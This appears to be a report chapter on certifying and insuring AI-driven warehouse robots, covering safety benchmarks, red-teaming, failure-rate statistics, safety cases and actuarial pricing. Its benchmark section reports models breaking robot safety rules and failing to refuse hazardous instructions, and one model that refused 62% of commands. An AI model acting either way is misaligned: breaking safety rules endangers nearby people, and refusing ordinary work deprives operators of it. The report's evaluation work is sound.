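### Does the robot recognise danger?

Some robots use a general AI model to interpret requests and plan what to do. *LEASH* (2026) notes that leading models, including GPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, can now control robots with little adaptation. Such a model might refuse a dangerous request, or notice a hazard that a separate safety layer cannot detect. The warehouse robot has no such model, but its maker might add one so that staff could instruct it in their own words.

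The best-known tests are Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmarks. The original version included questions based on injuries reported by hospitals. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) reports that two models, both now old, gave the desired answer about 90% of the time. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, by Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, presents the second version. It tests common-sense knowledge, such as whether a box may be too heavy to lift or whether a child should get a hot cup of coffee. It also adds questions about the limits of a particular robot and videos, generated by Veo, in which a danger develops (*Gemini Robotics 1.5*, 2025).

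According to the summary in *ARC* (2026), models did better with text than with video, and none reasoned adequately about what a specific robot's body could safely do. Small models that fit on a robot did worse than large ones in data centres. These gaps matter to an assessor because a robot works from camera images, has a particular body, and often has to run its model on board.

A model can recognise a hazard and still fail to refuse a dangerous instruction. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) summarises a 2024 test with 450 hazardous tasks in simulated homes, in which the models refused only 5–10% of the hazardous instructions. It also describes models that were good at perceiving hazards but refused almost no hazardous instructions.

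More recent results vary widely between models. *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?* (2026) tested how often language models broke safety rules while directing a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid. Each model handled 500 turns of conversation under each of two conditions. The Claude and Gemini models broke no rules. GPT-4o-mini, an older and smaller model, broke them 34 times under one condition and 29 under the other, and a small open model broke them 180 and 65 times. A larger open model also broke none, but only by refusing 62% of its commands. A buyer would soon switch off a warehouse robot that refused so many commands, so evaluators need to report how much useful work a robot does alongside its safety score.

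Even a perfect score would not show whether the robot can act in time. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) lists tests of when a model would intervene in a video and tests in which a simulated world keeps moving while the model computes its response, but finds no benchmark that times the whole response on a real robot. Google DeepMind's models can detect people who enter the work area and are designed to stop in response, but the company's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* calls this feature "not a guaranteed safety-rated system".

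### What the reports leave out

Researchers write most of these reports for other researchers, who mainly want to know which policy or training method is better, so an assessor or underwriter has to ask for much more information.

| Detail | What a typical report gives | What the warehouse robot's assessor or underwriter would ask |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | A model's name, perhaps with a version number | Is this exact version on the robots for sale? |
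| Operating conditions | One type of arm at a table, with a few objects | Do the results hold for these aisles, loads, speeds and lights? |
| Choice of scenes | Hard, hand-picked or generated scenes | How often would each scene occur in a normal shift? |
| Severity | Success, failure or, rarely, a safety stop | What did the robot hit or drop, how hard, and near whom? |
| Exposure | Number of attempts | How many hours did it run, and how often were people nearby? |
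| Independence | The testers' names and employers | Who chose the tests, who paid, and who decided what to publish? |

The version matters because small differences can change the results. The Toyota team finished its evaluation before discovering an error in how it had prepared the training data, so any corrected policy would differ from the one it tested. Developers' documents can help identify the version. Google DeepMind's model card, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), gives the publication date and names the general model that the robot model is based on, Gemini 3.5 Flash. However, a warehouse robot's maker would probably adapt such a model further, and would then need a record of its own version.

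Operating conditions can affect a robot's test results more than the choice of policy does. In Arkhangelskiy's tests, swapping the sides of the camera and the bin changed GR00T's completion rate by 22 points, more than the gap between GR00T and π0.5. A report that omitted the camera's position would leave out one of the main reasons for the result.

The largest omission is how serious each failure was, which neither a success rate nor a list of failed tasks shows. The Toyota team's forms recorded mishaps such as a dropped apple, which is more detail than most testers collect. But one of the team's tasks was slicing an apple, and an underwriter would want to know where the blade moved during that task.

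The number of attempts also makes the testing look more extensive than it is. If each of the 1,600 real attempts in the Veo study lasted eight seconds, like the simulated ones, they would add up to about three and a half hours of movement. The busier customer's warehouse robots run for 200,000 hours a year. The trials also don't show how a robot behaves at the end of a long shift, with a dusty camera or a worn gripper.

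The independence of these tests is hard to judge. Google DeepMind and the Toyota team tested their own policies. Karl Pertsch, one of the lead researchers on RoboArena, had helped develop the policy that performed best, but the evaluators didn't know which policies they were running, which is a good protection against bias. Arkhangelskiy's company had developed none of the four policies it tested, and it published a video of every run so that others could check its verdicts. But the company, rather than the developers, had to adapt the policies to the task. It used each one's default settings, and the developers might have got better results. An assessor or insurer that commissions its own tests will have to decide whether to let the maker set up the robot or to set it up as an ordinary customer would.

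## Why does a red-team report not support a certificate?

A red team shows that failures exist. Google DeepMind's testers found a scene in which a robot moved its gripper into a person's hand, and that one scene was enough to prove the policy could do it. A certificate requires evidence that dangerous failures are rare enough throughout the stated operating conditions, including in situations nobody has tried. A list of failures of any length cannot establish this, and even a short list may mean either that the robot is safe or that the testers didn't look very hard.

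The share of failed tests doesn't help either, because it depends on how the testers searched. Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, used simulation to test a company's driving software for trucks. Another vehicle cut in front of the truck while artificial noise, chosen in three different ways, distorted the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position.

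| How they chose the noise | Runs | Runs that ended in a collision |
|---|---|---|
| At random, from an assumed distribution of sensor errors | 2,000 | 0% |
| With a generative model trained on the most dangerous runs so far | 300 | 3.1% |
| With a reinforcement-learning agent rewarded for causing likely collisions | 300 | 94.6% |

All three rows describe the same software in the same manoeuvre. In preliminary runs, changing one setting of the reinforcement-learning search raised the software's collision rate from 3% to 96%. That kind of search also tends to converge on one pattern of failure, so hundreds of collisions may all be examples of the same problem.

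A robot can still have bugs after a red team finds none. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that red teams with limited access or resources often miss bugs, and that results vary with the team's members, their instructions and the number of rounds of attack. A red-team report can therefore be grounds for refusing a certificate but not for issuing one.

### How many clean trials a claim needs

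Testers can put an upper limit on the failure rate only if their trials resemble ordinary use. The simplest case is a test with no failures. Suppose the robot fails to stop in a fraction *p* of all approaches, and the trials are independent. The chance of *n* trials without a failure is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A test with no failures rules out, with 95% confidence, any *p* for which this chance is below 5%. The upper limit is the *p* for which the chance is exactly 5%, which gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). For large *n*, this is close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

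*Physical AI* gives the upper limit on the failure rate as 5.8% after 50 trials without a failure, and 1% after 300. Research on learned policies often aims for limits in this range. *CORE-RL* (2026), for example, calculates that about 45 episodes without a failure are enough to certify, with 90% confidence, that a simulated robot fails at most 5% of the time. A warehouse would not accept a stop function with a 5% failure rate.

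A single failure raises the limit from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*, and two failures raise it to 6.3/*n*. The limit is also invalid if testers start again after a failure and report only the last, clean run. A robot that fails in 1% of approaches has a 5% chance of getting through 300 trials without a failure. If its maker can try 20 times, the chance of at least one clean run is about 63%. An assessor should therefore ask for the abandoned runs too.

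The same formula works for hours. The warehouse robot's stop needs PL d, which allows at most 1 dangerous failure per million hours, so the maker would need 3 million hours of testing without a dangerous failure. A fleet of 100 robots working 20 hours a day would take about four years. The busier customer's 40 robots would take 15 years. If one robot failed to stop during the test, the maker would need 4.7 million hours.

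The target is just as hard to meet when counted in approaches instead of hours. If people approach each robot 10 times an hour, 1 failure per million hours is 1 miss in 10 million approaches, and showing that rate takes 30 million approaches without a miss. The maker could stage approaches faster than they happen in a warehouse. At one approach a minute each, 100 robots would finish in 250 days, but test staff walking the same lines in the same hall would poorly represent the people in real aisles.

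Nobody runs a test like this for a conventional laser scanner, because its maker can calculate the performance level (PL) from component failure rates. That calculation leaves out a trained network's mistakes, so direct testing has to provide more of the evidence. No standard yet requires the maker to count the network's misses towards PL d, and an assessor might accept a weaker figure. But the assessor would then have to explain why a stop is allowed to fail more often because of its network than because of its wiring.

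### From a finding to a rate

A red-team finding can help estimate risk if someone supplies the numbers it lacks. Suppose the red team discovers that the warehouse robot's detector often misses a cleaner kneeling beside a pallet.

| Number needed | Illustrative value | Where it would come from | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often the scene occurs | Once in 100,000 robot-hours | Camera recordings, cleaning rotas, interviews with staff | Rare scenes leave few records |
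| How often the robot fails in it | 20% | Repeated trials, for example 10 failures in 50 | The 95% interval runs from 10% to 34% |
| How often a failure injures someone | 5% | Accident records, impact speeds and force measurements | Nobody can test it on people |

Multiplying the three numbers gives 1 injury in 10 million hours from this scene. The red team can supply only the second number, and only if it repeats the scene often enough after finding it. Most red teams instead move on to look for the next failure.

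Errors in the three numbers also multiply. If cleaners kneel in the aisles five times as often as the records suggest, the true failure rate is 34%, and 10% of failures injure someone, the scene causes 17 times as many injuries as estimated.

The estimate should not reassure the assessor, even though the busier customer, whose fleet runs 200,000 hours a year, could expect only one such injury every 50 years. A performance level counts dangerous failures whether or not anyone is hurt, so the last factor does not apply. Without it, the scene produces 2 failures to stop per million hours, which is already twice the limit for PL d.

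### The failures nobody has found

The maker can repeat this calculation for every scene on the red team's list and add up the results, but the total leaves out the scenes nobody searched. Those scenes add an unknown amount and may well include the worst ones.

Ecologists have a similar problem when they estimate how many species they have yet to see, and *STADS* (2018) applies their methods to software testing. One of these methods, the Good–Turing estimate, divides the number of species seen exactly once by the total number of observations to estimate the chance that the next observation will be of a new species. For the warehouse robot, a "species" is a kind of failure. Suppose reviewers go through recordings of 10,000 ordinary approaches and find 12 kinds of missed person, four of which occurred only once. The estimated chance that the next approach reveals a new kind is 4 in 10,000.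 At 10 approaches an hour, that is a new kind of failure about every 250 hours.

*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) turns this idea into a rule for deciding when to stop testing. After every trial, the method calculates an upper limit on the chance of a new kind of failure. Testers can check this limit as often as they like and stop once it is low enough, without weakening the statistical guarantee. On records of AI coding agents, the method gave tighter limits than a standard Good–Turing bound.

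The method needs trials drawn from ordinary use, or from a distribution that differs from ordinary use in a way the testers know. A red team's log meets neither condition, because the team picks scenes for their difficulty. The limit on the failure rate also cannot fall much below 3/*n* after *n* trials, since a rarer failure will probably not show up in the test. A maker can therefore use the method to learn how much is still unknown, but reaching the target still takes millions of approaches without a failure.

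### Giving difficult scenes less weight

Importance sampling lets testers run difficult scenes more often than they occur in use without distorting the estimated failure rate. The testers choose scenes at random, but give difficult ones a higher probability and record the probabilities. They then weight each failure by the scene's probability in use divided by its probability in the test.

In the kneeling cleaner example, the scene occurs once in 100,000 hours, or once in a million approaches at 10 approaches an hour. The testers use it in 200 of 1,000 trials, or one in five, so each failure in it has a weight of 1 in a million divided by 1 in 5, which is 0.000005. If the robot fails in 40 of the 200, the estimate is 40 × 0.000005 ÷ 1,000, or 2 failures in 10 million approaches. This matches the 2 failures per million hours calculated above. In ordinary operation, the maker would wait 500,000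 hours on average to see one failure of this kind.

If the other 800 trials produce no failures, they put an upper bound of 3/800, or about 0.4%, on the failure rate across all other kinds of approach. At 10 approaches an hour, that still allows almost 4 failures every 100 hours. The maker therefore has a good estimate of the failure rate in the scene it knew about, but almost no information about the rate in other scenes.

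He, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model*, used importance sampling on several robots. A simulated four-legged robot failed in about 3.6 of every 10,000 runs, so ordinary sampling would have needed about 280,000 runs to collect 100 failures. They used a trained model to pick out risky terrain and weighted the results to correct for this choice. In tests with a real robot arm, the weights were so uneven that 50 trials were equivalent to only about 12 equally weighted ones. They also caution that the scenes they sampled from may not match those a robot meets in use.

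Every scene that can occur in use must also have some chance of being selected. In one test problem in *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025), failures occurred in three separate regions, and a method that missed the third gave a biased failure probability. For a robot, missing a region would make the estimate too low, and the error would not show in the weights.

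Choosing scenes also may not always be better than simply running the machine. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches for self-driving cars using simple probability models, and neither was better in every case.

### Starting from earlier evidence

Unlike the 3/*n* formula, Bayesian methods take into account what the assessor knew before the test. The assessor starts with a probability for each possible failure rate (the prior) and updates them with the test results. But few assessors could defend a complete prior, and if the test produces no failures to correct it, a badly chosen prior can decide the result.

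*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) describes a more cautious version called conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only one belief, such as "I am 90% confident that the failure rate is no higher than the designers' goal", and then uses whichever prior consistent with it gives the least favourable answer. For a test with no failures, this prior puts 90% probability on a failure rate exactly at the goal and 10% on a rate just above the permitted limit, where a bad system is hardest to tell from a good one.

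Let *g* be the goal, *L* the permitted limit, *θ* the confidence before testing, and *n* the number of clean hours. The assessor's confidence that the failure rate is below *L* is then at least

*θ*(1 − *g*)ⁿ ÷ [*θ*(1 − *g*)ⁿ + (1 − *θ*)(1 − *L*)ⁿ]

For the warehouse robot, suppose the limit is 1 failure per million hours and the goal is 1 per 10 million. The number of failure-free hours needed for 95% confidence depends heavily on what was believed about the failure rate before testing.

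| Confidence in the goal before testing | Clean hours needed | Time for 100 robots at 20 hours a day |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.8 million | 14 months |
| 50% | 3.3 million | 4.5 years |
| 10% | 5.7 million | 8 years |

Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern for self-driving cars. To show that a car causes no more fatal accidents per mile than human drivers, the classical method needs 275 million miles without a fatality. Their method needs 69 million if the assessor was already 90% confident that the car was a hundred times safer than human drivers, but 476 million if the assessor was only 10% confident.

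The maker of the warehouse robot would find a starting figure of 90% hard to justify. Zhao and colleagues have in mind systems with a simple conventional safety layer, which engineers can verify by established methods and compare with the record of similar layers. A newly trained detector has no such record, and if a red team keeps finding people the detector misses, the assessor has a reason to lower the starting figure. The method also can't support a claim stricter than the goal, however long the test runs without a failure.

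A result that is cautious for one purpose may be too optimistic for another. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, stress that the least favourable prior depends on the claim. An assessor wants confidence that the failure rate is below a limit, while an underwriter may want the expected number of failures. If the underwriter uses the assessor's prior, the estimate may be too low.

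### Narrower operating conditions

The maker can also reduce what it has to prove. Suppose it requires every site to control access to the aisles, so that people approach a robot at most once every 10 hours, as at the busier customer's warehouse. One failure per million hours then equals one per 100,000 approaches, and the test needs 300,000 approaches without a failure instead of 30 million. With 100 robots, each approached once a minute, the test could be finished in 50 hours. The difficulty would be making the staged approaches varied enough to represent real ones.

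Such a condition has to hold at every site, even under foreseeable misuse. An instruction that cleaners may enter only when the robots are off would rule out the case of the kneeling cleaner on paper, but a gate that stops the robots when it opens would be much better evidence that the condition holds.

Zhao and colleagues make a similar point about industrial and farm vehicles in restricted areas. If one failure in 1,000 miles is tolerable there and the assessor is already 90% confident that the vehicle meets a goal ten times stricter, fewer than 1,000 miles without a failure are enough.

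### A safety case for the person detector

None of these methods is sufficient alone, so the maker needs a way to combine them. One way is a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for stated operating conditions. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) sets out six stages for building a safety case for a trained component: scope, safety requirements, data, training, verification, and installation in the whole system.

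The best-known standard for safety cases of autonomous machines is the American UL 4600. Its third edition covers vehicles and other products that work without human supervision, according to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023). The standard sets requirements for the quality of the safety argument, as Mobility Engineering Technology's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard* explains, but prescribes no tests or technology. Its scope, reproduced by GlobalSpec, describes these requirements as "necessary, but possibly not sufficient" for an acceptable case. UL 4600 is not a European harmonised standard, but the maker could use its lists to look for gaps.

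In a safety case, red-teaming finds hazards nobody had thought of and tests whether the fixes work. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) describes how ISO 21448, the car industry's standard for hazards that arise when nothing is broken, separates known hazardous situations from unknown ones. Developers test the known ones directly and search for the unknown ones, which they can fix and retest once found.

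Suppose the warehouse robot's maker responds to the kneeling cleaner by adding an ultrasonic sensor near the floor, which stops the robot for any object that isn't on the warehouse map. The red team repeats the scene 300 times with different people, clothes and pallets, and the robot stops every time. The failure rate in this scene is now at most 1%. Because the scene occurs once in 100,000 hours, it contributes at most 1 failure in 10 million hours. Showing this by ordinary operation would take 30 million hours without a failure. For a rare hazard that someone has already found, a few hundred targeted trials can therefore provide much stronger evidence than years of routine running.

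The main claim of the safety case would be that, in lit aisles with adult staff, the robot fails to stop for a person less than once per million hours. The maker can divide this limit among four supporting claims.

| Supporting claim | Failures allowed per million hours | Evidence | What would defeat the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty components rarely disable the stop | 0.4 | Failure-rate calculation; tests with unplugged cables | One cause, such as overheating, disables both channels |
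| The robot stops for people kneeling beside pallets | 0.1 | 300 clean trials; records of how often the scene occurs | Cleaners kneel there more often than the records show |
| It stops for people in the other scenes the red team found | 0.2 | Fixes, repeated trials and frequencies for each scene | A fix for one scene makes another worse |
| It stops for everyone else | 0.3 | Separate tests of the network and the ultrasonic sensor | Both overlook the same person |

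The last claim is the weakest. Direct testing would take 10 million clean hours. But if the network and the ultrasonic sensor fail independently, the chance that both miss someone is the product of their separate miss rates. At 10 approaches an hour, each would then need a miss rate below about 1 in 5,800. Showing that would take around 17,000 clean trials of each, which is a large but feasible test.

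The assessor should examine the word "independently" closely. A cleaner kneeling against a mapped shelf may depend on the network alone. Thick winter clothing might both hide a person's outline from the cameras and absorb ultrasound. The maker could slow the robot near shelves and run trials with people in winter coats. Some doubt would still remain, but the assessor would know which claim it affected.

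A real safety case would be much longer. Borg and colleagues published a complete one for a trained pedestrian detector that triggers emergency braking in a driving simulator. The process required 34 pieces of evidence, even though they deliberately kept the operating conditions minimal. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) shows how a conservative Bayesian result can serve as one piece of evidence in a safety case.

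### Dependent trials, new sites and persuasive arguments

All these calculations can go wrong if the trials are not independent. If 30 people each walk towards the robot 100 times, the test has 3,000 trials but covers only 30 people. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* points out that, for unfamiliar objects, the number of objects matters rather than the number of attempts. By the same reasoning, the test can show only that the robot tends to miss at most about 10% of people, rather than 0.1%.

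Doubt about whether tests are independent can even make a long clean record count against a system. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) models an assessor who suspects that successive test outcomes are linked. The assessor's confidence rises at first with each clean test but eventually falls, because an extremely long clean run suggests that the tests are too easy or that the testers aren't noticing failures. The maker can reduce this suspicion by varying the people, clothes and lighting, and by reporting how many of each it used. It can also cover a camera without telling the testers, to check that they record the failure.

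Conditions may also differ from those in the test. Zhao and colleagues consider a car that has driven 69 million clean miles in one city and then moves to another. If the assessor is 99% confident that the second city is no more dangerous for the car, it needs 19 million more clean miles there. At 80% confidence, it needs 170 million, which is more than the first city required. A warehouse robot's record could lose much of its value in the same way when the robot moves to a new site or gets a new version of its detector. The practical answer is to keep comparing each site with the assumptions in the safety case, such as how often people kneel in the aisles.

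A safety monitor's records need to separate missed dangers from false alarms. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) studies a monitor that either allows a vehicle's planned movement or intervenes. If the monitor's log counts both kinds of error together, an assessor can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions even when trying to be cautious. Misses are harder to record than false alarms because a robot that has overlooked a person has nothing to log, so someone has to review the video to find them.

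The most serious objection is that the maker writes the safety case, chooses its evidence, frequencies and division of the limit, and wants it to succeed. A well-written argument can make weak evidence look strong. UL 4600 only partly addresses this. According to *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, the assessor mainly audits whether the case is complete and traceable, while the development team does the substantive technical assessment. The assessor's report states how far the case conforms to the standard but does not disclose what the case contains, so an underwriter who sees only that report would not learn that the case's last claim depends on independence.

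One remedy is to require the maker to list everything that could defeat each claim and to answer each item. Salako and Muhammad mention Assurance 2.0, an approach that treats such "defeaters" explicitly. A maker can still leave out the awkward ones, so someone else should look too. A notified body could give the safety case to an independent red team and ask it to find a person whom both the network and the ultrasonic sensor miss.

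## What does an underwriter need in order to price a robot?

To set a premium, an underwriter first estimates the expected loss by multiplying the exposure, the number of claims per unit of exposure, and the average cost of a claim. The insurer then adds its expenses, its profit and a margin in case the estimate is wrong. Car insurers have decades of records for all three inputs to the expected loss, but for a robot run by a learned policy, the underwriter can usually be sure only of the exposure.

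The underwriter also has to choose a unit of exposure. According to PYMNTS's *Insurers Price Robots by the Day, Robotaxis by the Mile* (2026), insurers have started to use days for robots. Days are easy to count, but they don't measure how often a robot meets people. The two warehouse customers whose robots meet 50 and 20,000 people a year would pay the same daily rate unless the underwriter adjusted it. Encounters would be a better unit if the robots counted them reliably, but operating hours are a workable compromise.

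### A year without claims

A larger customer might have 200 warehouse robots that each run 4,000 hours a year, or 800,000 hours in total. Suppose the fleet has no claims in its first year. The rule of three for clean trials also applies to claims, so at 95% confidence the true average could still be as high as 3 claims a year. If the average claim costs 50,000 dollars, claims at that rate would cost 150,000 dollars a year, or 750 dollars per robot.

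| Years without a claim | Robot-hours | Upper limit on claims per year | Upper limit on expected loss per robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 million | 3.0 | 750 dollars |
| 3 | 2.4 million | 1.0 | 250 dollars |
| 5 | 4 million | 0.6 | 150 dollars |
| 10 | 8 million | 0.3 | 75 dollars |

The later rows assume that the robots, their software and the warehouse stay the same, which is unlikely. The 750 dollars is only the highest average loss consistent with the record. An underwriter who charges that much may lose the customer to a competitor who guesses, perhaps correctly, that the average loss is 100 dollars.

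The average cost of a claim is just as uncertain. If 95 of every 100 claims cost 10,000 dollars and the other five cost 810,000, the average is 50,000, but there is a 60% chance that the first ten claims include none of the large ones. The insurer would then estimate the average at 10,000 dollars, a fifth of the true figure.

Court awards can be much larger than these claims. *Automated Vehicles* (2025), a briefing by the law firm Clyde & Co, cites a Florida jury's award of 329 million dollars in a case involving Tesla, equal to 6,580 claims of 50,000 dollars. Insurance Business' *Autonomous vehicle insurers fear nuclear verdicts despite safer roads* (2026) reports an underwriter's warning that robotaxis may injure fewer people without reducing liability losses in American courts.

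### How much a short record counts

Actuaries have a standard way to combine a customer's own record with that of similar customers, called credibility weighting. Open Actuarial Textbooks' *Experience Rating Using Credibility Theory* gives the basic formula:

rate = *Z* × the customer's own average + (1 − *Z*) × the average for the comparable group

The weight *Z* runs from 0 to 1. One common rule gives a record full weight when the number of claims would be within 5% of its expected value at least 90% of the time. BattleActs, a study site for actuarial exams, calculates this threshold as (1.645 ÷ 0.05)², or about 1,082 claims, because 90% of a normal distribution lies within 1.645 standard deviations of the mean. Below that number, the weight is the square root of the ratio of claims to 1,082, so ten claims give a weight of 9.6%.

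If those ten claims arose in 5 million robot-hours, the customer's own rate is 2 per million hours. If the rate for comparable machines is 4, the combined estimate is 3.8, so a claim rate half the group's lowers the estimate by only 5%. An actuary who bases the weight on observed claims gives no weight to a year without claims. At 1 claim per million hours, the 200-robot fleet would need to operate for about 1,350 years before its record received full weight.

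The thresholds of 5% and 90% are conventions. An insurer satisfied with being within 20% would need only 68 claims, and ten claims would then get 38% credibility. The 1,082 figure applies only to estimating the number of claims. For estimating their total cost at the 5% and 90% thresholds, the textbook's formula also includes how much individual claims vary in size. The mixture of 10,000-dollar and 810,000-dollar claims would require about 14,200 claims.

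### Comparable machines, judgement and contract terms

Because the robot's own record carries so little weight, most of the price comes from the comparable group and from the underwriter's judgement about how this robot differs from it. The calculation for the 200 robots might look like this, using invented figures.

| Step | Figure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Claims record of conventional driverless trucks | 0.5 per million hours | 0.5 |
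| Staff share the aisles all day | × 2 | 1.0 |
| The stop has a certificate and good test results | × 0.7 | 0.7 |
| The picking policy is new | × 1.5 | 1.05 |
| Exposure | × 0.8 million hours | 0.84 claims a year |
| Average claim | × 50,000 dollars | 42,000 dollars, or 210 per robot |
| Margin for uncertainty | + 140 dollars | 350 dollars per robot |
| Expenses and profit, at 30% of the premium | ÷ 0.7 | 500 dollars per robot |

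A red-team report or a certificate affects this price through the judgement factors. If the underwriter should have set each of the three factors a third higher, the true expected loss is about 500 dollars per robot and the premium leaves nothing for expenses.

The underwriter can also use the policy's terms to reduce the losses from a bad estimate. Capping payouts at 250,000 dollars per claim would cut the average cost of the mixed claims from 50,000 to 22,000 dollars, and the upper limit after one clean year from 750 to 330 dollars per robot. The customer would pay the rest of any larger claim. A deductible of 10,000 dollars, which the customer pays on each claim, would remove 95% of the claims but only 20% of the cost.

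### What underwriters ask about

Proposal forms, on which customers answer an insurer's questions, are mostly private, so the public evidence comes largely from brokers, consultants and lawyers, who describe in general terms what insurers want. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a think-tank report mainly about generative AI, says that underwriters at the insurer Beazley now ask structured questions about AI governance as a condition of cover. It also says insurers have no national standard for evaluating a customer's use of AI.

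The most specific statement of what underwriters need for robots comes from Chris Raimondo, an insurance consultant at EY. He expects insurers to underwrite "software versioning, sensor capabilities, and data generated by the vehicle" (quoted in Snape, *Physical AI boom heralds deeper disruption for insurers than generative AI*). Actuarial Review's *Autonomous vehicles hit bumps in the road* similarly tells actuaries to check whether data on driverless cars come from the current software. The table combines such statements with what the calculation needs.

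| Information | What it affects | Public basis |
|---|---|---|
| Site, task and load | Exposure and average claim | Madhok advises customers to assess each application separately |
| How close people come | Claim frequency | Madhok recommends zones, sensors and shut-off systems |
| Certificates, audits and test reports | Comparison with other machines | Madhok says insurers may require safety audits and hazard testing |
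| Incident logs | Claim frequency and average claim | US car insurers want such data on robotaxis; for robots, an inference |
| Software versions and control of updates | Whether the past record still counts | Snape; Actuarial Review |
| Contracts with the maker and contractors | The customer's share of a loss | Clyde & Co expects more defendants and more policies per claim |

No public source shows how much any of these answers changes a premium. A certificate for the stop might lower the premium by 30%, as in the invented calculation, or insurers might require one before they give a quote.

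Incident logs could be more useful than claims because near misses are much more common. If a fleet has 300 emergency stops for every injury, a year with one injury provides 300 events to study. The underwriter would need to know what counts as an event, how many hours the log covers and which software was running. A customer that records few near misses may have a safe fleet or a poor log, and video from a sample of shifts would help the underwriter tell which.

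In *A robot just beat Usain Bolt's record*, an article for the trade magazine Insurance Business, Sellers (2026) tells insurers to watch the work events at Beijing's humanoid robot games, such as sorting packages and connecting cables, rather than the sprint. These events are closer to the work insurers cover, but an underwriter would still need to know what damage the robots caused during them.

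### Which policy pays

The same accident can fall under different policies depending on who or what is harmed. If the warehouse robot breaks an employee's wrist, workers' compensation usually pays in the United States, whether or not anyone was at fault. Germany's statutory accident insurers have a similar role. If the robot injures a visiting contractor or damages a customer's goods, the claim normally goes to the warehouse operator's general liability policy.

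A claim that the robot was defective goes to the maker's product liability policy. American employees generally cannot sue their own employer for an accident at work, but they can sue the robot's maker. The workers' compensation insurer can also try to recover its payments from the maker. The maker's insurer may therefore pay for injuries at sites it has never inspected. Madhok adds cyber insurance, for losses from hacking or software failure, and business interruption insurance, for income lost while the robots are out of action.

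Contracts determine who ultimately pays much of the cost. A warehouse operator may have agreed to compensate the maker for any claim caused by poor training, or may have given up its right to recover money from the maker. The operator's insurer would then bear losses that another customer's insurer could pass on, so it needs to read the purchase contract as well as the safety documents.

### What the loss records contain

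Existing records of robot injuries do not provide a claim frequency. Madhok cites US occupational data on 77 robot-related accidents between 2015 and 2022, which caused 93 injuries, including finger amputations and fractures. An underwriter cannot turn these counts into a rate without the number of robots or the hours they worked. Given the period, most of the robots must also have been conventional rather than AI-driven.

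The circumstances of the accidents are more informative. Madhok cites guidance from the US safety regulator, which says that robot accidents often happen during programming, testing or maintenance, when a machine starts unexpectedly. An underwriter who asks only about staff in the aisles could miss the risk to a technician who reaches into a robot while its protective stop is switched off.

Makers' robots have not yet worked enough hours to fill the gap. Even if the 65,000 hours worked by Agility's earlier Digits had led to no claims, the upper limit on the claim rate would be about 46 per million hours. The expected loss for the 200-robot fleet could then be as high as 9,200 dollars per robot.

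### Waymo's claims record

Driverless cars have much better data. The reinsurer Swiss Re and the robotaxi company Waymo jointly studied liability claims, which are other people's demands for payment, from 25.3 million miles driven without a human driver. They compared Waymo's claims in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin with a benchmark for human drivers matched by postcode (Jang, 2026, *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*).

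Waymo had nine claims for property damage and two for injuries, 88% and 92% fewer than the main benchmark. Compared with recent cars that have modern driver assistance, the reductions were 86% and 90%. These estimates are uncertain because there were so few claims. Two injury claims are compatible with an average of anywhere from 0.2 to 7.2, so the reduction against the main benchmark could be anything from about 71% to 99%, which is large even at the low end. The comparison does not cover the cost of the claims.

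Later studies cover more miles but count crashes instead of claims. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from IIHS, an American research institute funded by car insurers, covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Waymo's cars were in 68% fewer crashes that a person would typically report to the police than human drivers were. Waymo reports 271.3 million driverless miles to June 2026, with 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance.

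The US insurers' association NAMIC says insurers still need credible data on claim frequency, severity, causes and repair costs before they can price automated miles differently from human-driven ones, according to Washington (2026), in *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments*. Repair costs matter because a driverless car carries expensive sensors. Insurance Business' *Robotaxi incidents put autonomous vehicle risk models under pressure* likewise points out that fewer incidents do not guarantee a lower total cost if each one costs more.

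### Why the driving data transfer poorly

Waymo's results do not transfer easily even between cities. IIHS found 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix but only 35% fewer in San Francisco, and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. *Rise of the machines*, the source of these figures, limits its results to the driverless vehicles it studied, which excludes other robotaxi companies. Most of those companies do not disclose the miles they drive, so IIHS could not calculate their crash rates.

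Jang tried to measure how much cities differ, using 648 Waymo crashes over about 116 million miles. The study uses a different credibility formula, in which the weight given to a city's own record also depends on the size of those differences. The weights were between 0.12 and 0.46. Under this formula, a city needs about 56 million miles before its own record counts for half of its rate.

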